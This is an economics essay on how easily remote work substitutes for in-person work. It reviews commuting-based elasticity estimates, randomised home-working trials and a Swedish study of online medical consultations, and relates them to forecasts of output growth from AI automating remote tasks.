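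A low σ need not mean slow growth, however. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that partial automation can bring a short surge in growth if it happens within ten years, even while people remain necessary for some tasks. In Barnett's pessimistic case, output roughly doubles and then stalls. If that doubling took a decade, growth during it would be about three times the usual US rate.

### What happens when displaced workers move

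Much of that pessimistic doubling comes from Barnett's assumption that half of the displaced remote workers take in-person jobs. Once remote work is so abundant that only in-person work limits output, the ceiling on output rises in proportion to the number of in-person workers, which here grows by 26%. If σ were 0.3, the ceiling would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 times the starting output, so the workers' move would add more than the AI does. The same move raises the critic's ceiling from 2.3 to roughly 3. If every displaced worker moved, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be 2.3.

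This makes the speed of retraining nearly as important as σ in the pessimistic cases, and we can't estimate that speed from the output figures for 2020. In-person jobs disappeared faster than remote ones that year, the reverse of what the forecasts assume. *How AI Could Benefit Workers* uses an older example, from England in 1830, when farm labourers rioted and broke the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work. Areas with more alternative employment had few riots or none.

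## What elasticity do studies of home and office work give?

If we count people by where they work, the fall in US output in 2020 implies a σ of a little under 5. A few economists have estimated this mode elasticity more directly, mostly to predict rents, commuting and the demand for offices. Their estimates run from about 1 to 7, so home and office work are probably imperfect substitutes. The best-known estimate uses no pandemic data.

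### Commuting time as a price

Measuring σ requires variation in the relative price of two inputs. A day at home has no posted price, but a day at the office requires a commute, and some people commute much further than others. *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2020) uses this difference as a stand-in for a price. If people with long commutes work at home far more often than people with short ones, home days replace office days easily and σ is high.

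In the April 2021 draft of the paper, a graduate's output follows a CES formula whose two inputs are the same person's work at home and work at the office. The worker chooses the mix, taking into account pay, commuting time and the cost of space to work in. Written in terms of σ, the best choice is:

ln(O/H) = (σ − 1) ln A − 0.18(σ − 1) ln r − (0.82σ + 0.18) ln(1 + t)

- O and H are the worker's days at the office and at home.
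- A is productivity at the office relative to productivity at home.
- r is the rent of office space relative to the rent of space at home.
- t is the daily round trip as a fraction of an eight-hour day, so a commute of 30 minutes each way gives t = 0.125.
- 0.18 is the share of output that pays for work space, a figure from earlier research.

In words, people go to the office more when they get more done there, and less when the commute is long or space at home is cheap. The last term identifies σ. Suppose a graduate with a 30-minute commute works at home 9% of the time. If the commute were an hour each way, the home share would rise to 11.7% at σ = 3, 13.6% at σ = 5 and 15.7% at σ = 7. The estimate of σ therefore depends on quite small differences in behaviour.

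The data come from an official US survey in 2017 and 2018, in which people kept a diary for one day and reported how often they worked full days at home. Davis and colleagues limited their sample to 1,771 graduates who worked at least four days a week and commuted on their diary day. On average, these graduates spent 91% of their working days at the office.

People report their commute times imprecisely, and over 90% of the times in the survey are multiples of five minutes. These errors weaken the measured link between commute time and days worked at home, so the uncorrected estimate of σ, about 3, is too low. Most people in the sample reported two commutes, so Davis and colleagues used each report as an instrumental variable for the other, keeping only the variation the two shared. This raised the estimate to 4.5.

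The method works only if the errors in the two reports are unrelated, and they probably aren't. About half of the people with two commutes gave exactly the same time for both, which would happen if, for example, they rounded both 26 and 27 minutes to 30. Davis and colleagues therefore tried several correlations between the errors. A correlation of 0.1 gives a σ of 4.7, 0.25 gives 5.2 and 0.5 gives 7.4. Their preferred value of 5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, which is a judgement. Their reported range of 3 to 7 runs from no correction to a correlation of about 0.5.

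### What could bias the commuting estimate

The estimate of σ will be too high if people who work well at home move to distant suburbs, because they will have both long commutes and many home days. Davis and colleagues checked for this by controlling for age, sex, race, marital status, industry and occupation. The uncorrected estimate stayed at about 3 with or without these controls, so a large bias would have to come from something that matters much more than occupation. This makes a large bias less likely but does not rule it out.

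A bigger worry is that the regression omits the equation's rent term. Homes further from the centre are cheaper, so people with long commutes can also more easily afford a home office, and the estimated effect of commuting includes the effect of lower rent. Elsewhere in the model, the draft uses rents from inner and outer New York and one-way commutes of 30 and 50 minutes, which are averages for nine metropolitan areas. With those figures, a true σ of about 3 would produce an estimate of 5.

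Another bias works in the other direction and lowers the estimate of σ. The model assumes that workers choose freely where to work, but before the pandemic many could not. Bick, Blandin and Mertens (2020), in *Work from Home Before and After the COVID-19 Outbreak*, surveyed people who had commuted every day in February 2020 and had since begun to work at home in the same job. About 63% said that their employer had required them to commute, and only 18% said that they had preferred it. A worker whose employer requires her to commute cannot respond to a long commute by working at home, however well she could do the job there.

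The sample also excludes people who never commute, since they have no commute to report. These people have replaced office work with home work completely, so leaving them out probably lowers the estimate of σ too, but there were few of them. In a separate survey that the later version of the paper uses, about 40% of workers did some work at home and only 5% mainly worked there.

### The revised estimate

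By February 2023 Davis and colleagues had replaced the regression. The revised model has two kinds of firm, one that allows full days at home and one that doesn't, which partly addresses the objection about strict bosses. It covers workers with and without degrees, in occupations that Dingel and Neiman classify as possible to do from home. It now also accounts for rents and for the money, as well as the time, that workers spend commuting.

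Davis and colleagues then chose values for ten unknown parameters so that the model matched ten facts from before the pandemic. These included the shares of workers living in the central county and in the suburbs of 21 large US cities, the shares working at firms that allow home days, and the share of days worked at home. The estimate of σ depends mainly on comparing graduates in the centre, whose one-way commute averages 26 minutes, with graduates in the suburbs, whose commute averages 48. The more the two groups' home days differ, given rents and travel costs, the higher σ must be.

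The result is a σ of 3.56, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.002 to 6.105. Including rents may partly explain the drop from 5, but so much else changed between the versions that it's hard to be sure. The interval is very wide, so the data rule out very little above 1. It is symmetric only because of the approximation behind it. Davis and colleagues first estimated ρ at 0.72, with a standard error of 0.1, and converting the ends of ρ's 95% confidence interval into σ gives roughly 2 to 12.

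In the abstract of their 2024 paper in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Davis and colleagues call work at home "a complement to work at the office". They explain in the 2023 draft that they mean only that the two are imperfect substitutes, not that σ is below 1. Several other models assume that home and office work are perfect substitutes.

Davis and colleagues have good reason to reject perfect substitution. If a day at home could replace a day at the office at a constant rate, each worker would choose whichever was better and stay there all week. But before the pandemic, most people who worked at home did so only now and then. Davis and colleagues suggest this is because most jobs mix tasks. Work that needs concentration goes better at home, where colleagues don't interrupt, while joint projects are easier to start in the same room.

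### How they use the pandemic

Both versions estimate σ from behaviour before 2020. Davis and colleagues then take σ as known and ask how much more productive home work must have become to explain the pandemic rise in home days. In the 2021 draft they assumed that the share of days graduates work at home would triple, from 10% to 30%, and inferred that productivity at home had risen 46% relative to the office. The inferred rise would have been 100% at σ = 3 and 31% at σ = 7. In the 2023 version they assumed that home days would rise fourfold, which required productivity gains of 82% for graduates and 48% for other workers.

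The assumption that home days would rise fourfold came from surveys of what workers and firms expected, and it has proved accurate. Zhang (2025), in *Productivity Externalities of Working from Home*, puts the home share of US workdays at 28% in 2024, against about 7% before the pandemic. The Kenan Institute's *Optimizing Flexible Work for the Future*, with data up to January 2026, still puts it above a quarter. But the rise in home days is an input to the calculation, so the accuracy of the assumption doesn't confirm σ. It also doesn't confirm that productivity caused the rise, because a change in what workers and employers wanted could also have raised home days.

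### An estimate that does use the pandemic

Eberly, Haskel and Mizen (2021), in *"Potential Capital," Working From Home, and Economic Resilience*, estimated σ from pandemic data for seven rich countries. They started from the puzzle Barnett noticed, that output fell so little. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, hours at the workplace fell by nearly 30 log points (log points are close to percentages for small changes; a fall of 30 log points is 26%). Labour accounts for about two thirds of output, so this alone should have cut output by about 20 log points. Industrial electricity use suggests that firms also used their buildings and machines about 20 log points less, which should have cut output by another 7.

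Workplace inputs alone thus imply a fall in output of about 26 log points, but the actual fall averaged 14. Eberly and colleagues attribute 8 points of the 12-point difference to people working at home and 3 to the houses, laptops and internet connections they used there.

The gap between 26 and 14 is not evidence of a high σ, because the method multiplies each input's change by its share of income, which gives the same answer whatever σ is. The method also assumes that an hour at home earns the same pay as an hour at the workplace, and it uses pay to measure what the hour contributes. A low σ would show up, if anywhere, in the part of the change in output that the inputs can't explain.

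To estimate σ, Eberly and colleagues used a Bank of England survey that asked British firms how much distancing, masks and other Covid measures had raised their unit costs. The increase in wholesale and retail was 3% at first and later 6%, while in recreation it passed 15% by the end of 2020. The researchers treated these costs as a tax on using the workplace and measured how far home work rose in industries where the tax went up more. This approach is appealing because firms did not choose the virus, whereas ordinary wage differences reflect many characteristics of workers and jobs.

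Their six main estimates of σ run from 1.14 to 3.27, and they conclude that σ is consistently above 1. But the data cover only 13 industries and at most four quarters, so the margins of error are large, and none of the six estimates differs significantly from 1 at the 5% level. A variant without controls for each quarter gives 2.82, which is just significant at that level.

Furlough further complicates the estimate. The British government paid 80% of the wages of furloughed workers, who did no work, so many hotels and restaurants used neither home nor workplace labour. Eberly and colleagues counted these workers as workplace labour, and σ rises from 1.14 to 1.95 when they drop hotels and restaurants from the sample. The cost measure may push the estimate of σ up. Firms reported the increase in their average costs, but the measures behind it applied only to on-site work. The cost of using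 the workplace therefore probably rose by more than firms reported, which would imply a lower σ for the same response.

Eberly and colleagues want to know whether σ exceeds 1 because, when it is below 1, an input can be used less as it becomes more productive. Home work could therefore shrink as it becomes more productive, although people tend to assume it would grow. Their example is domestic servants, whose work became vastly more productive with the arrival of household appliances. Paid domestic work in the US nevertheless fell from eight hours per household a week in 1900 to one in 1950.

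### Models that assume the answer

Other economists chose σ in advance. In Bick and colleagues' model, a job needs one unit of labour wherever the worker does it. Some people would finish it faster at home and others slower, and each works entirely in one place. Home and office are therefore perfect substitutes for any one worker, but the workforce responds gradually because each rise in the cost of going to work leads only some people to switch to working from home. A gradual response across many workers is thus poor evidence about σ for any one of them. Evidence that one worker's home and office days are imperfect substitutes has to come from people who split their week, and this form of the model doesn't explain why they do.

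Delventhal, Kwon and Parkhomenko likewise assumed perfect substitution in a model of where people live and work. The assumption matters because people who never need the office can move to a different city, while people who need it twice a week can only move further out. Davis and colleagues object that working from home only some days contradicts perfect substitution. Other researchers seem to have moved toward their view. Zhang notes that later work by Delventhal and Parkhomenko allows imperfect substitution, and her own model does too.

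A third group of studies attributes the imperfect substitution to workers' tastes. In Kaplan, Moll and Violante's model of pandemic policy, people dislike work at home and work at the office separately. *Measuring the Productivity of Working from Home* (Braun, Cyronek and Rupert, 2022) has a similar set-up. An hour at home produces a fixed fraction of what an hour at the workplace does, so the two are perfect substitutes in production. People still split their time because each extra hour in one place is harder to bear than the last.

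Braun and colleagues report an elasticity of 2.6, which is not comparable with the other estimates because it is the exponent in the formula for how much workers dislike their hours. It implies that a 1% rise in the relative productivity of home work raises the ratio of home hours to workplace hours by about 0.6%. This 0.6 measures how workers choose their hours, so it doesn't mean that home and office work are complements.

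The estimate behind it is also fragile. Braun and colleagues had no direct measure of productivity at home, so they compared 1,363 workers according to whether they were paid for work they did there. Their calculation treats being paid as equivalent to a rise in home productivity by a factor of 2.7. The data don't determine that factor, which results only from coding pay as 0 or 1 in an equation that uses logarithms.

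The implications for AI depend heavily on whether the limit comes from production or from workers' tastes. If home work replaces office work imperfectly because some tasks go worse over a video link, an AI agent working over the same link may face the same problem, but it won't if the reason is that people get lonely or bored at home.

### The estimates side by side

More recent papers mostly use σ rather than measure it. Zhang fits her model to US data from 2022 to 2024 to estimate how much workers raise each other's productivity. Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2024), in *Winners and Losers from the Work-from-Home Technology Boon*, find that the rise in home working hurts people whose jobs can't move home, because it raises house prices. Four years after the paper's first draft, the estimated loss still ranges from the equivalent of 1% to 9% of these workers' consumption, depending on how easily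 home work replaces work on site.

| Study | What replaces what | For whom | Source of variation | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davis and colleagues, 2021 draft | Days at home for days at the office | US graduates, 2017–18 | Length of commute | 5 (range 3 to 7) |
| Davis and colleagues, 2023 draft | Days at home for days at the office | US workers in jobs possible from home, before the pandemic | Home days in city centres and suburbs, given rents and travel costs | 3.56 (1.002 to 6.105) |
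| Eberly and colleagues | Labour at home for labour at the workplace | 13 British industries, 2020 | Cost of Covid measures | 1.14 to 3.27 |
| Bick and colleagues | Doing a job at home for doing it on site | US workers, 2020–21 | None, assumed | Infinite |
| Braun and colleagues | Hours at home for hours at the workplace, in production | US workers, 2003–19 | None, assumed | Infinite |
| Epoch AI | People at home for people elsewhere | US economy since 2008 | Changes over time | 12.9 |

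Only the British estimate uses the pandemic as a natural experiment on the price of working in person, and it is one of the least precise. The pre-pandemic estimates from commuting are better founded, and for graduates in office jobs a σ between 2 and 7 seems a reasonable guess.

### Why these are not the number the forecasts need

Epoch AI's forecast needs the task elasticity, but in the studies by Davis and colleagues both inputs are work that can be done remotely. An office worker's week contains several kinds of task, so σ partly reflects how far she can put off meetings and do spreadsheets instead, but the data don't cover work that can't be done at home.

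Davis and colleagues' models keep the two elasticities separate. In the 2021 draft, only graduates can work at home. The elasticity between a graduate's home and office days is 5, while the elasticity between graduates' work and everyone else's is set at 1.5, based on earlier research on wages. In the 2023 version, every firm employs one worker and all firms make the same product, so an accountant's output can replace a bricklayer's one for one. This simplifies the model and is harmless in a study of office rents, but anyone who used the model as a guide to AI would be assuming an infinite task elasticity without evidence.

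Confusing the two elasticities can greatly inflate the output calculated with the CES formula. In the earlier example, where AI multiplies remote work by 100, output rises to 1.5 times its starting level if the task elasticity is 0.5. Using 3.56 instead, a published estimate of the elasticity between home work and office work, gives 24.5 times the starting level.

The mode elasticity has a much smaller role in the correct formula, where it determines how much extra home-type work adds to total remote-capable work when the number of office days stays the same. Suppose home days start as 10% of remote-capable work and AI multiplies them by 100. Remote-capable work then rises about sixfold if the mode elasticity is 3.56 and eightfold if it is 7. With a task elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 1.40 times its starting level in the first case and 1.43 times in the second.

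## Did people who worked from home produce as much?

Davis and colleagues inferred the relative productivity of home and office from how often people stayed at home. Other economists measure it more directly, by counting the calls, correct keystrokes or lines of code that similar workers produce in each place. Their main estimates of how working at home affects productivity range from a loss of almost a fifth to a gain of 13%. The most reliable estimates come from trials that randomly assigned people to work at home or in the office.

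### Trials that assigned people at random

In *Does Working from Home Work?*, Bloom, Liang and colleagues (2015) report what they believe was the first randomised trial of home working. The Chinese travel agency Ctrip asked 996 call-centre staff in Shanghai whether they would like to work at home four days a week. About half were interested, and 249 of them qualified because they had at least six months' experience, broadband and a private room. Those with even-numbered birthdays worked this schedule for nine months, while the others stayed at the office. Both groups had the same equipment, tasks and pay scheme.

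Home workers' performance rose by 13%. Most of the gain came from extra working time, because they took fewer breaks and sick days and so spent 9% more minutes per shift taking calls. Calls per minute rose by 4%, which staff attributed to the quiet at home. Relative productivity is output per hour, so strictly the trial shows that home workers were about 4% more productive. Two measures of quality did not change.

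When the trial ended, Ctrip let everyone choose again. Two thirds of the control group, who had all volunteered to work from home ten months earlier, now chose the office, often because they feared being lonely. Half of the home workers went back to the office, especially those who had done relatively badly at home. After people made these choices, the gain from working at home rose to 22%.

Ctrip, now called Trip.com, later tested letting staff work from home two days a week. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, followed 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance for six months from August 2021. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays. Most of them did so only about one day a week, usually Friday.

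The number of people who quit fell by a third, from 7.2% to 4.8%, and performance hardly moved. On a five-point scale of performance grades, the data rule out a difference of more than about 0.15 points in any of the four half-yearly reviews that followed. Among the 653 software engineers, Bloom and his co-authors could rule out a change of more than 10% in lines of code. The evidence on promotions is weaker, since in two of the four half-years they could not exclude a gap of two percentage points. (James Liang, a co-author of both studies, co-founded the company. He was its chairman during the first trial.)

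Home workers did much worse than office workers in an experiment in Chennai, India. For *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023) set up their own data-entry business in 2017 and hired 235 people for eight weeks each. They assigned 124 to work at home and 111 to work in an office, with the same laptops, tasks, pay and 35-hour week. Home workers came in on Mondays to hand in their work. Their laptops photographed them every 15 minutes so that nobody could pass the job to someone else.

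The home workers were 18% less productive, measured by correct entries typed per minute. Two thirds of the gap appeared on the first day, and the rest developed because office workers learned faster. Before assigning locations, Atkin and his co-authors asked applicants where they wanted to work. The 37% who wanted to work at home typed 12% faster in the entry tests, but they were 27% less productive at home than at the office, compared with 13% for those who preferred the office. Much of this difference seems to come from family duties, which make people want to be at home and also interrupt them there.

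Atkin and colleagues give good reasons why their result differs from Ctrip's. Ctrip's volunteers already had office habits and a quiet room, while many of the Chennai workers had never had an office job and lived in crowded, noisy homes. The Ctrip result therefore looks close to the best case for routine work. The Chennai sample isn't fully representative either, because the researchers hired only people who said they would accept either location. Even so, in the early rounds 40 of the 50 people who wanted to work from home but were assigned to the office quit at once. The main results come from later rounds, after the researchers added a bonus worth about a week's pay.

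### What happened when offices closed

Outside trials, remote and office workers differ because people choose their jobs. Emanuel and Harrington (2023), in *Working Remotely?*, used the pandemic to separate this selection from the effect of remote work. They studied the call centres of a large US retailer, which in early 2020 had 344 workers hired to work remotely and 1,592 hired to work on site. Software routed calls to both groups at random from the same queues, yet the remote workers answered 12% fewer calls per hour.

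That gap has two parts:

- The selection effect is the difference between remote hires and on-site hires when both work at home.
- The treatment effect is the difference between on-site hires working at home and the same people working at the office.

Researchers normally can't observe on-site hires working at home, so they can't separate the effect of working from home from selection, meaning differences between the people hired for remote and on-site jobs. In April 2020 the company closed its call centres and sent everyone home. The on-site hires were still 8% more productive than the remote hires, so selection accounted for about two thirds of the original gap.

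The treatment effect is harder to estimate, because the pandemic also sent more shoppers online, and everyone's calls per hour rose. Emanuel and Harrington therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among on-site hires with the change among people who had been remote all along, for whom only the pandemic was new. Relative to that group, the on-site hires' calls per hour fell by 0.15, or 4%. This is the effect of remote work only if the pandemic affected both groups equally. In support of that assumption, the groups' calls per hour had not been diverging before the closure, and no similar relative fall occurred during the previous year's holiday rush. People who had chosen to switch to remote work before the pandemic also became 3.5% slower.

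Quality also fell slightly. Customers of the newly remote workers spent 11% longer on hold, and 24% longer if the worker had been in the job less than six months. New staff could no longer ask a colleague sitting nearby. But customer satisfaction scores did not change measurably.

The 4% estimate is small, and its sign has changed between versions of the paper. In a draft from June 2021, Emanuel and Harrington reported that remote work in the same firm's call centres raised productivity by 7–8%. Later versions drop the data from 2018, for which workers' schedules were unavailable, and measure calls per scheduled hour on the phone. These changes may explain the reversal, because the firm moved some remote workers from calls to emails and chat during the pandemic. The selection effect has the same sign in every version, so it is the firmer result.

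Selection also helps explain why firms offered so little remote work before 2020. Remote workers at this retailer were promoted at less than half the rate of their on-site peers, which could put off ambitious people. In the published version, Emanuel and Harrington (2024) calculate that savings on rent and staff turnover could outweigh the lost productivity, but not the cost of attracting weaker workers. Remote work doesn't always attract weaker workers, though. In Chennai the better typists wanted to work from home, and at Trip.com the people who volunteered for hybrid work had the same past grades as those who didn't.

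In *Work from Home & Productivity*, Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth (2022) studied more complex jobs, using records for over 10,000 professionals at HCL Technologies, an Indian IT company that sent everyone home in March 2020. Supervisors set each person monthly targets, such as a number of finished code segments, and the study measured output as the percentage of the target met. Average output barely changed, from 100.8% to 100.3% of target, but people worked longer hours. Gibbs and his co-authors conclude that output per hour fell by 8% to 19%.

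This estimate rests almost entirely on hours. At least half of the monthly output figures are exactly 100, so people who became faster at home would hardly show up in the output measure. The measures of hours also disagree:

- Software that recorded active use of work programs put the daily increase at 1.6 hours, or about 31%.
- The time between starting and finishing work grew by 20%, from 7.6 to 9.2 hours a day.
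- Microsoft's calendar and email records, for about 900 of the staff, showed weekly hours up by 10%.

With output flat, these three estimates of the rise in hours imply that output per hour fell by about 24%, 17% and 9% respectively. A loss in productivity therefore seems likely, but its size is uncertain. There was also no comparison group that stayed in the office, and people may work longer in a lockdown because they have little else to do. Gibbs and colleagues reply that hours jumped in the first month at home and did not rise and fall with infections afterwards.

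Their data on how people spent the day make the loss more believable. Online calls rose from fewer than one a week to 21, one-to-one meetings with managers became rarer, and time in uninterrupted blocks of two hours or more fell by nearly two hours a week. These changes matter more to a team building software than they would to a typist.

### What individual output leaves out

Counting each person's output misses what people do for their colleagues. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023, revised June 2026) measured some of this among software engineers at a large online retailer. Before the pandemic, some of the firm's teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings or had members elsewhere. When the offices closed in 2020, the teams that had sat together lost the most contact.

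Engineers at this firm review each other's code before it goes live, and their comments are a form of training. Before the offices closed, engineers on teams that sat together got about 24% more comments per program than those on teams split between two buildings. After the closure, their comments fell 18% relative to those of the split teams, which removed most of that advantage. Having teammates a ten-minute walk away reduced feedback as much as having them several states away.

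The firm called people back in 2022 and 2023, which allowed a second test, this time of returning to the office. After a three-day mandate, which in practice brought engineers in 1.9 days a week, those whose teammates were in the same building became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs, relative to those with distant teammates. The reduction for young and new engineers was about twice the average.

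Experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates, because they spent time helping them. A manager who counted only lines of code in the first months of remote work would have seen senior staff speed up but missed that juniors were learning less.

Emanuel and colleagues also found that when a new hire in another location joined a team that had sat together, the original members gave each other much less feedback, even though they still shared an office. This was probably because the whole team moved its meetings online. The finding raises a doubt about the hybrid trial at Trip.com, where birthdays decided who could stay at home, so most teams probably had members in both groups. If absences on Fridays made work harder for those left in the office, both groups would do worse, and comparing them would not reveal the loss.

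Comparing whole industries would avoid this problem, since an industry's output includes what colleagues do for one another. But industries with a lot of remote work are unusual in other ways. *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023) reports that full-time staff in the information sector worked at home 2.6 days a week in 2023, against 0.7 to 0.9 days in retail, hospitality, transport and manufacturing. The high-remote industries also pay more, depend more on computers and cluster in big cities, and any of these could explain a difference in productivity growth since 2020. Even similar firms differ in how much remote work they allow. In 2022, 45% of Honda's US advertisements for engineers allowed some remote work, while none of Tesla's did. Firms presumably decide partly by how well remote work suits them, so comparisons between firms are biased too.

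Emanuel and colleagues make one such comparison, using unemployment instead of output. From 2017–2019 to 2022–2024, unemployment among young graduates rose relative to that of older graduates in jobs that can be done from home, but not in other jobs. They attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, on the theory that firms stop hiring people they can no longer train easily. The gap opened before generative AI spread and remains after they allow for each occupation's exposure to AI. Attributing the rise to remote work is still a much bolder claim than the one about code reviews, because jobs that can be done from home are concentrated in a few industries with their own booms and slumps.

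### Why the results disagree

| Study | Workers | Time at home | What the researchers measured | Effect of being remote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2015 | 249 Chinese call-centre volunteers | 4 days in 5 | Calls per shift | +13% |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2024 | 1,612 Chinese graduates | About 1 day in 5 | Grades and lines of code | None detectable |
| Atkin and colleagues | 235 new data-entry workers in India | Nearly all | Correct entries per minute | −18% |
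| Emanuel and Harrington | US call-centre staff | All | Calls per hour | −4% |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Over 10,000 Indian IT professionals | All | Targets met per hour | −8% to −19% |
| Emanuel and colleagues | About 1,000 US software engineers | All | Feedback received on code | −18% |

The evidence only partly supports the common explanation that hybrid work is harmless and fully remote work does damage. The hybrid result fits, but a single trial with about one day a week at home is limited evidence. The effects of full-time home working also vary. When a Turkish call-centre company went fully remote in 2020, its staff took more calls per hour and quality improved by several measures, according to the Hoover Institution's summary of a 2024 conference.

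The results don't divide neatly by kind of task. Typing and answering phones are both very routine office work, yet studies of them span the full range, from −18% to +13%. Collaborative work does seem to suffer from extra meetings and lost feedback, but HCL's professionals still met their targets.

Two other differences seem to me to explain more. One is whether home is a decent place to work. Ctrip required a private room. In West Bengal, by contrast, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered data-entry jobs to women in 1,670 households and found that interruptions at home reduced their productivity. (Being able to work at home while minding children also raised the share who took a job from 15% to 48%, so total output could rise even as output per worker fell.)

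The other difference is how much the worker still has to learn. Emanuel and colleagues argue that remote work tends to raise the quantity of work in studies of experienced people and lower its quality among beginners. That fits the results from Ctrip, Chennai and the software engineers. It only partly fits the US call centres, where calls per hour fell about equally for new and experienced staff and only the quality measures were worse for new staff. The Turkish results don't fit well either, because the staff who had performed worst before the pandemic improved the most.

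How workers were paid may also matter. About half of the Ctrip workers' pay depended on performance, compared with 3% at the US retailer, and workers on piece rates need less supervision. But the Chennai workers also earned extra for each task above their target, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

Short studies can miss the effects of lost training, which take time to appear. At Ctrip, home workers were about half as likely to be promoted as office workers with the same performance, even though their output rose. The hybrid trial found no sign of a promotion gap over two years, but its participants were in the office most of the week.

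### What a productivity gap says about σ

These studies measure relative productivity at fixed mixes of home and office work. Anyone estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, has to allow for relative productivity, but the two are different quantities. σ describes how the value of another home day changes as the number of home days increases, and comparing two groups at two fixed mixes can't measure that.

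The hybrid trial is a good example. Suppose a worker's output follows the CES formula, with home days and office days as the inputs, and that working one day in five at home leaves her output unchanged. For each value of σ, the elasticity of substitution, there is a weight on home days that makes this true. With that weight, the formula gives her output if she worked only at home.

| σ between home and office days | Output from a full week at home, compared with a full week at the office |
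| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3.56 (Davis and colleagues' estimate) | 35% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 75% |
| Infinite | 100% |

Every row fits the trial's result equally well. To choose between them, a researcher would need to see the same kind of worker at a third mix, such as a full week at home. The other trials can't supply that figure because the jobs are too different to combine. Chennai's 18% loss would imply a σ of about 14, but Ctrip's 13% gain fits no value of σ, because under the CES formula a worker who gains nothing from the first day at home can't gain from the later ones. Bloom and colleagues say they are unsure whether their results extend to people who come in one day a week or less.

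For the AI forecasts, the productivity gap matters far less than σ between remote and in-person tasks. In the earlier example, AI multiplies remote work by 100. If all of that work suffered the full 18% penalty found in Chennai, remote work would rise only 82-fold. Output would then be 1.506 times its starting level instead of 1.507 if σ is 0.5, and 26 times instead of 31 if σ is 10.

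## Can an online medical consultation do the job of one in person?

When Ctrip's call-centre staff started working from home, only their own location changed, and callers probably never noticed. An online medical consultation also changes where the patient is, so the doctor can't listen to her chest or press on her abdomen. This seems to make little difference for many patients, but others need to see a doctor in person soon afterwards. On average, their extra care costs nearly as much as the online consultation saved.

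### Why it mattered which nurse answered

The best evidence is from *Online versus In-Person Services* (Dahlstrand, Le Nestour and Michaels, 2025), a study of a large digital healthcare firm in Sweden whose registered patients could see a doctor online or at one of its clinics. Patients ask for a consultation in the firm's app, and an algorithm usually connects them to an online doctor. When the doctors are busy, some patients go to the next free online nurse instead. The nurse decides whether the patient needs a doctor and, if so, whether to book an online or a clinic appointment.

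The sample covers 62 nurses and 8,907 of these cases from 2019 and 2020. The nurses referred 4,664 patients to a doctor, 43% of them online. Comparing patients sent online with those sent to a clinic would be misleading, because nurses tend to choose the clinic for people who need an examination. But the choice also depends on the nurse's habits. The share of referrals sent online ranged from 24% to 100% across nurses.

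Suppose one nurse sends 30% of these patients online and another sends 60%. The app gives each patient the next free nurse, so the two nurses see similar patients on average. If the share of patients who later go to an emergency department is 3.3 percentage points higher for the second nurse, the likely cause is that more of them went online. Dividing 3.3 by the 30-point difference in online share implies that an online consultation raises the chance of an emergency visit by 11 percentage points. The two nurses are invented, but 11 points is the study's estimate. Dahlstrand and colleagues use the nurse's online share as an instrumental variable, and they calculate it from the nurse's other patients so that a patient's own case can't affect it.

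The method measures the effect only on borderline patients, whom some nurses would send online and others to the clinic, and not on patients about whom every nurse would agree. The nurse had recorded only a symptom, such as a cough or a rash, for half of the borderline patients, compared with 37% of the whole sample.

The estimates would be wrong if patients didn't reach nurses at random, or if nurses who favour online care affected patients in some other way. Dahlstrand and colleagues found that patients' age, background and past illnesses did not predict the online share of the nurse they met. Nurses who sent more patients online were no more likely to send people to a doctor in the first place, and they had similar experience and error rates. However, nurses living in cities sent fewer patients online. The nurses also had little chance to affect patients' health directly, since they could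 not refer patients to specialists or sign sick notes, wrote no prescriptions in the sample, and typically spent four minutes with each patient they passed on.

### What happened to the patients

Online consultations took place almost three days sooner and were 15 minutes shorter, compared with an average of 40 minutes at the clinic. Doctors spent 23 fewer minutes with the patient but 6 more on notes and other administration. Across the firm, doctors did nearly twice as many consultations per hour in online shifts as in clinic shifts. Differences between the doctors explained only about 15% of that gap, and some of the rest must come from simpler cases online.

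Dahlstrand and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnoses, prescriptions, specialist referrals or patients' satisfaction, but their estimates are imprecise, so some differences could still be large. Doctors at the clinic diagnosed a specific condition, rather than just a symptom, in 68% of cases. The estimate for online consultations is 12 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 29 points lower to 5 points higher. Satisfaction is also hard to compare, because fewer than a third of patients rated their consultation, and online patients were much more likely to do so.

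Clearer differences appeared in the following weeks. Within 30 days, an online consultation raised the chance of a visit to an emergency department or urgent care centre by 11 percentage points, from 4% among clinic patients. It also raised the chance that the doctor booked an in-person revisit by 27 points, from 7%. Dahlstrand and colleagues think the main reason is caution among both doctors and patients. A short online meeting may also leave time for only one of a patient's problems.

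They found no significant effects on emergency visits, hospital admissions or employment over up to three years. But the sample is too small to rule out lasting harm, and all three estimates are worse for online patients. Their estimated rate of hospital admission is 9 percentage points higher, with an interval from 3 points lower to 21 points higher. The rate among clinic patients was only 11%.

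An in-person consultation cost taxpayers about 2,000 kronor and an online one 500. With the nurse and any prescriptions included, starting online saved 64%. Once follow-up care is also counted, the saving shrinks to 221 kronor, or about 7%. The interval around that estimate runs from a saving of about 1,500 kronor to an extra cost of about 1,100, so starting online could either save money or cost more. Dahlstrand, Le Nestour and Michaels (2024) put the remaining saving at about 20% in an earlier draft of the paper.

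Multiplying the extra follow-ups by their unit costs gives rough estimates of 380 kronor per online consultation for emergency visits, 540 for in-person revisits and 710 for hospital admissions. The admissions estimate is the least certain because the rise in admissions within 30 days was not statistically significant.

The average hides a large difference between patients. Dahlstrand and colleagues split the sample by whether a patient had been in hospital or an emergency department from three years to one month before the consultation.

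| Effect of going online | No recent hospital or emergency care (58% of patients) | Some recent care (42%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra in-person revisits per 100 patients | 16 | 50 |
| Extra emergency visits per 100 patients | 5 | 23 |
| Change in total cost | −41% | +45% |

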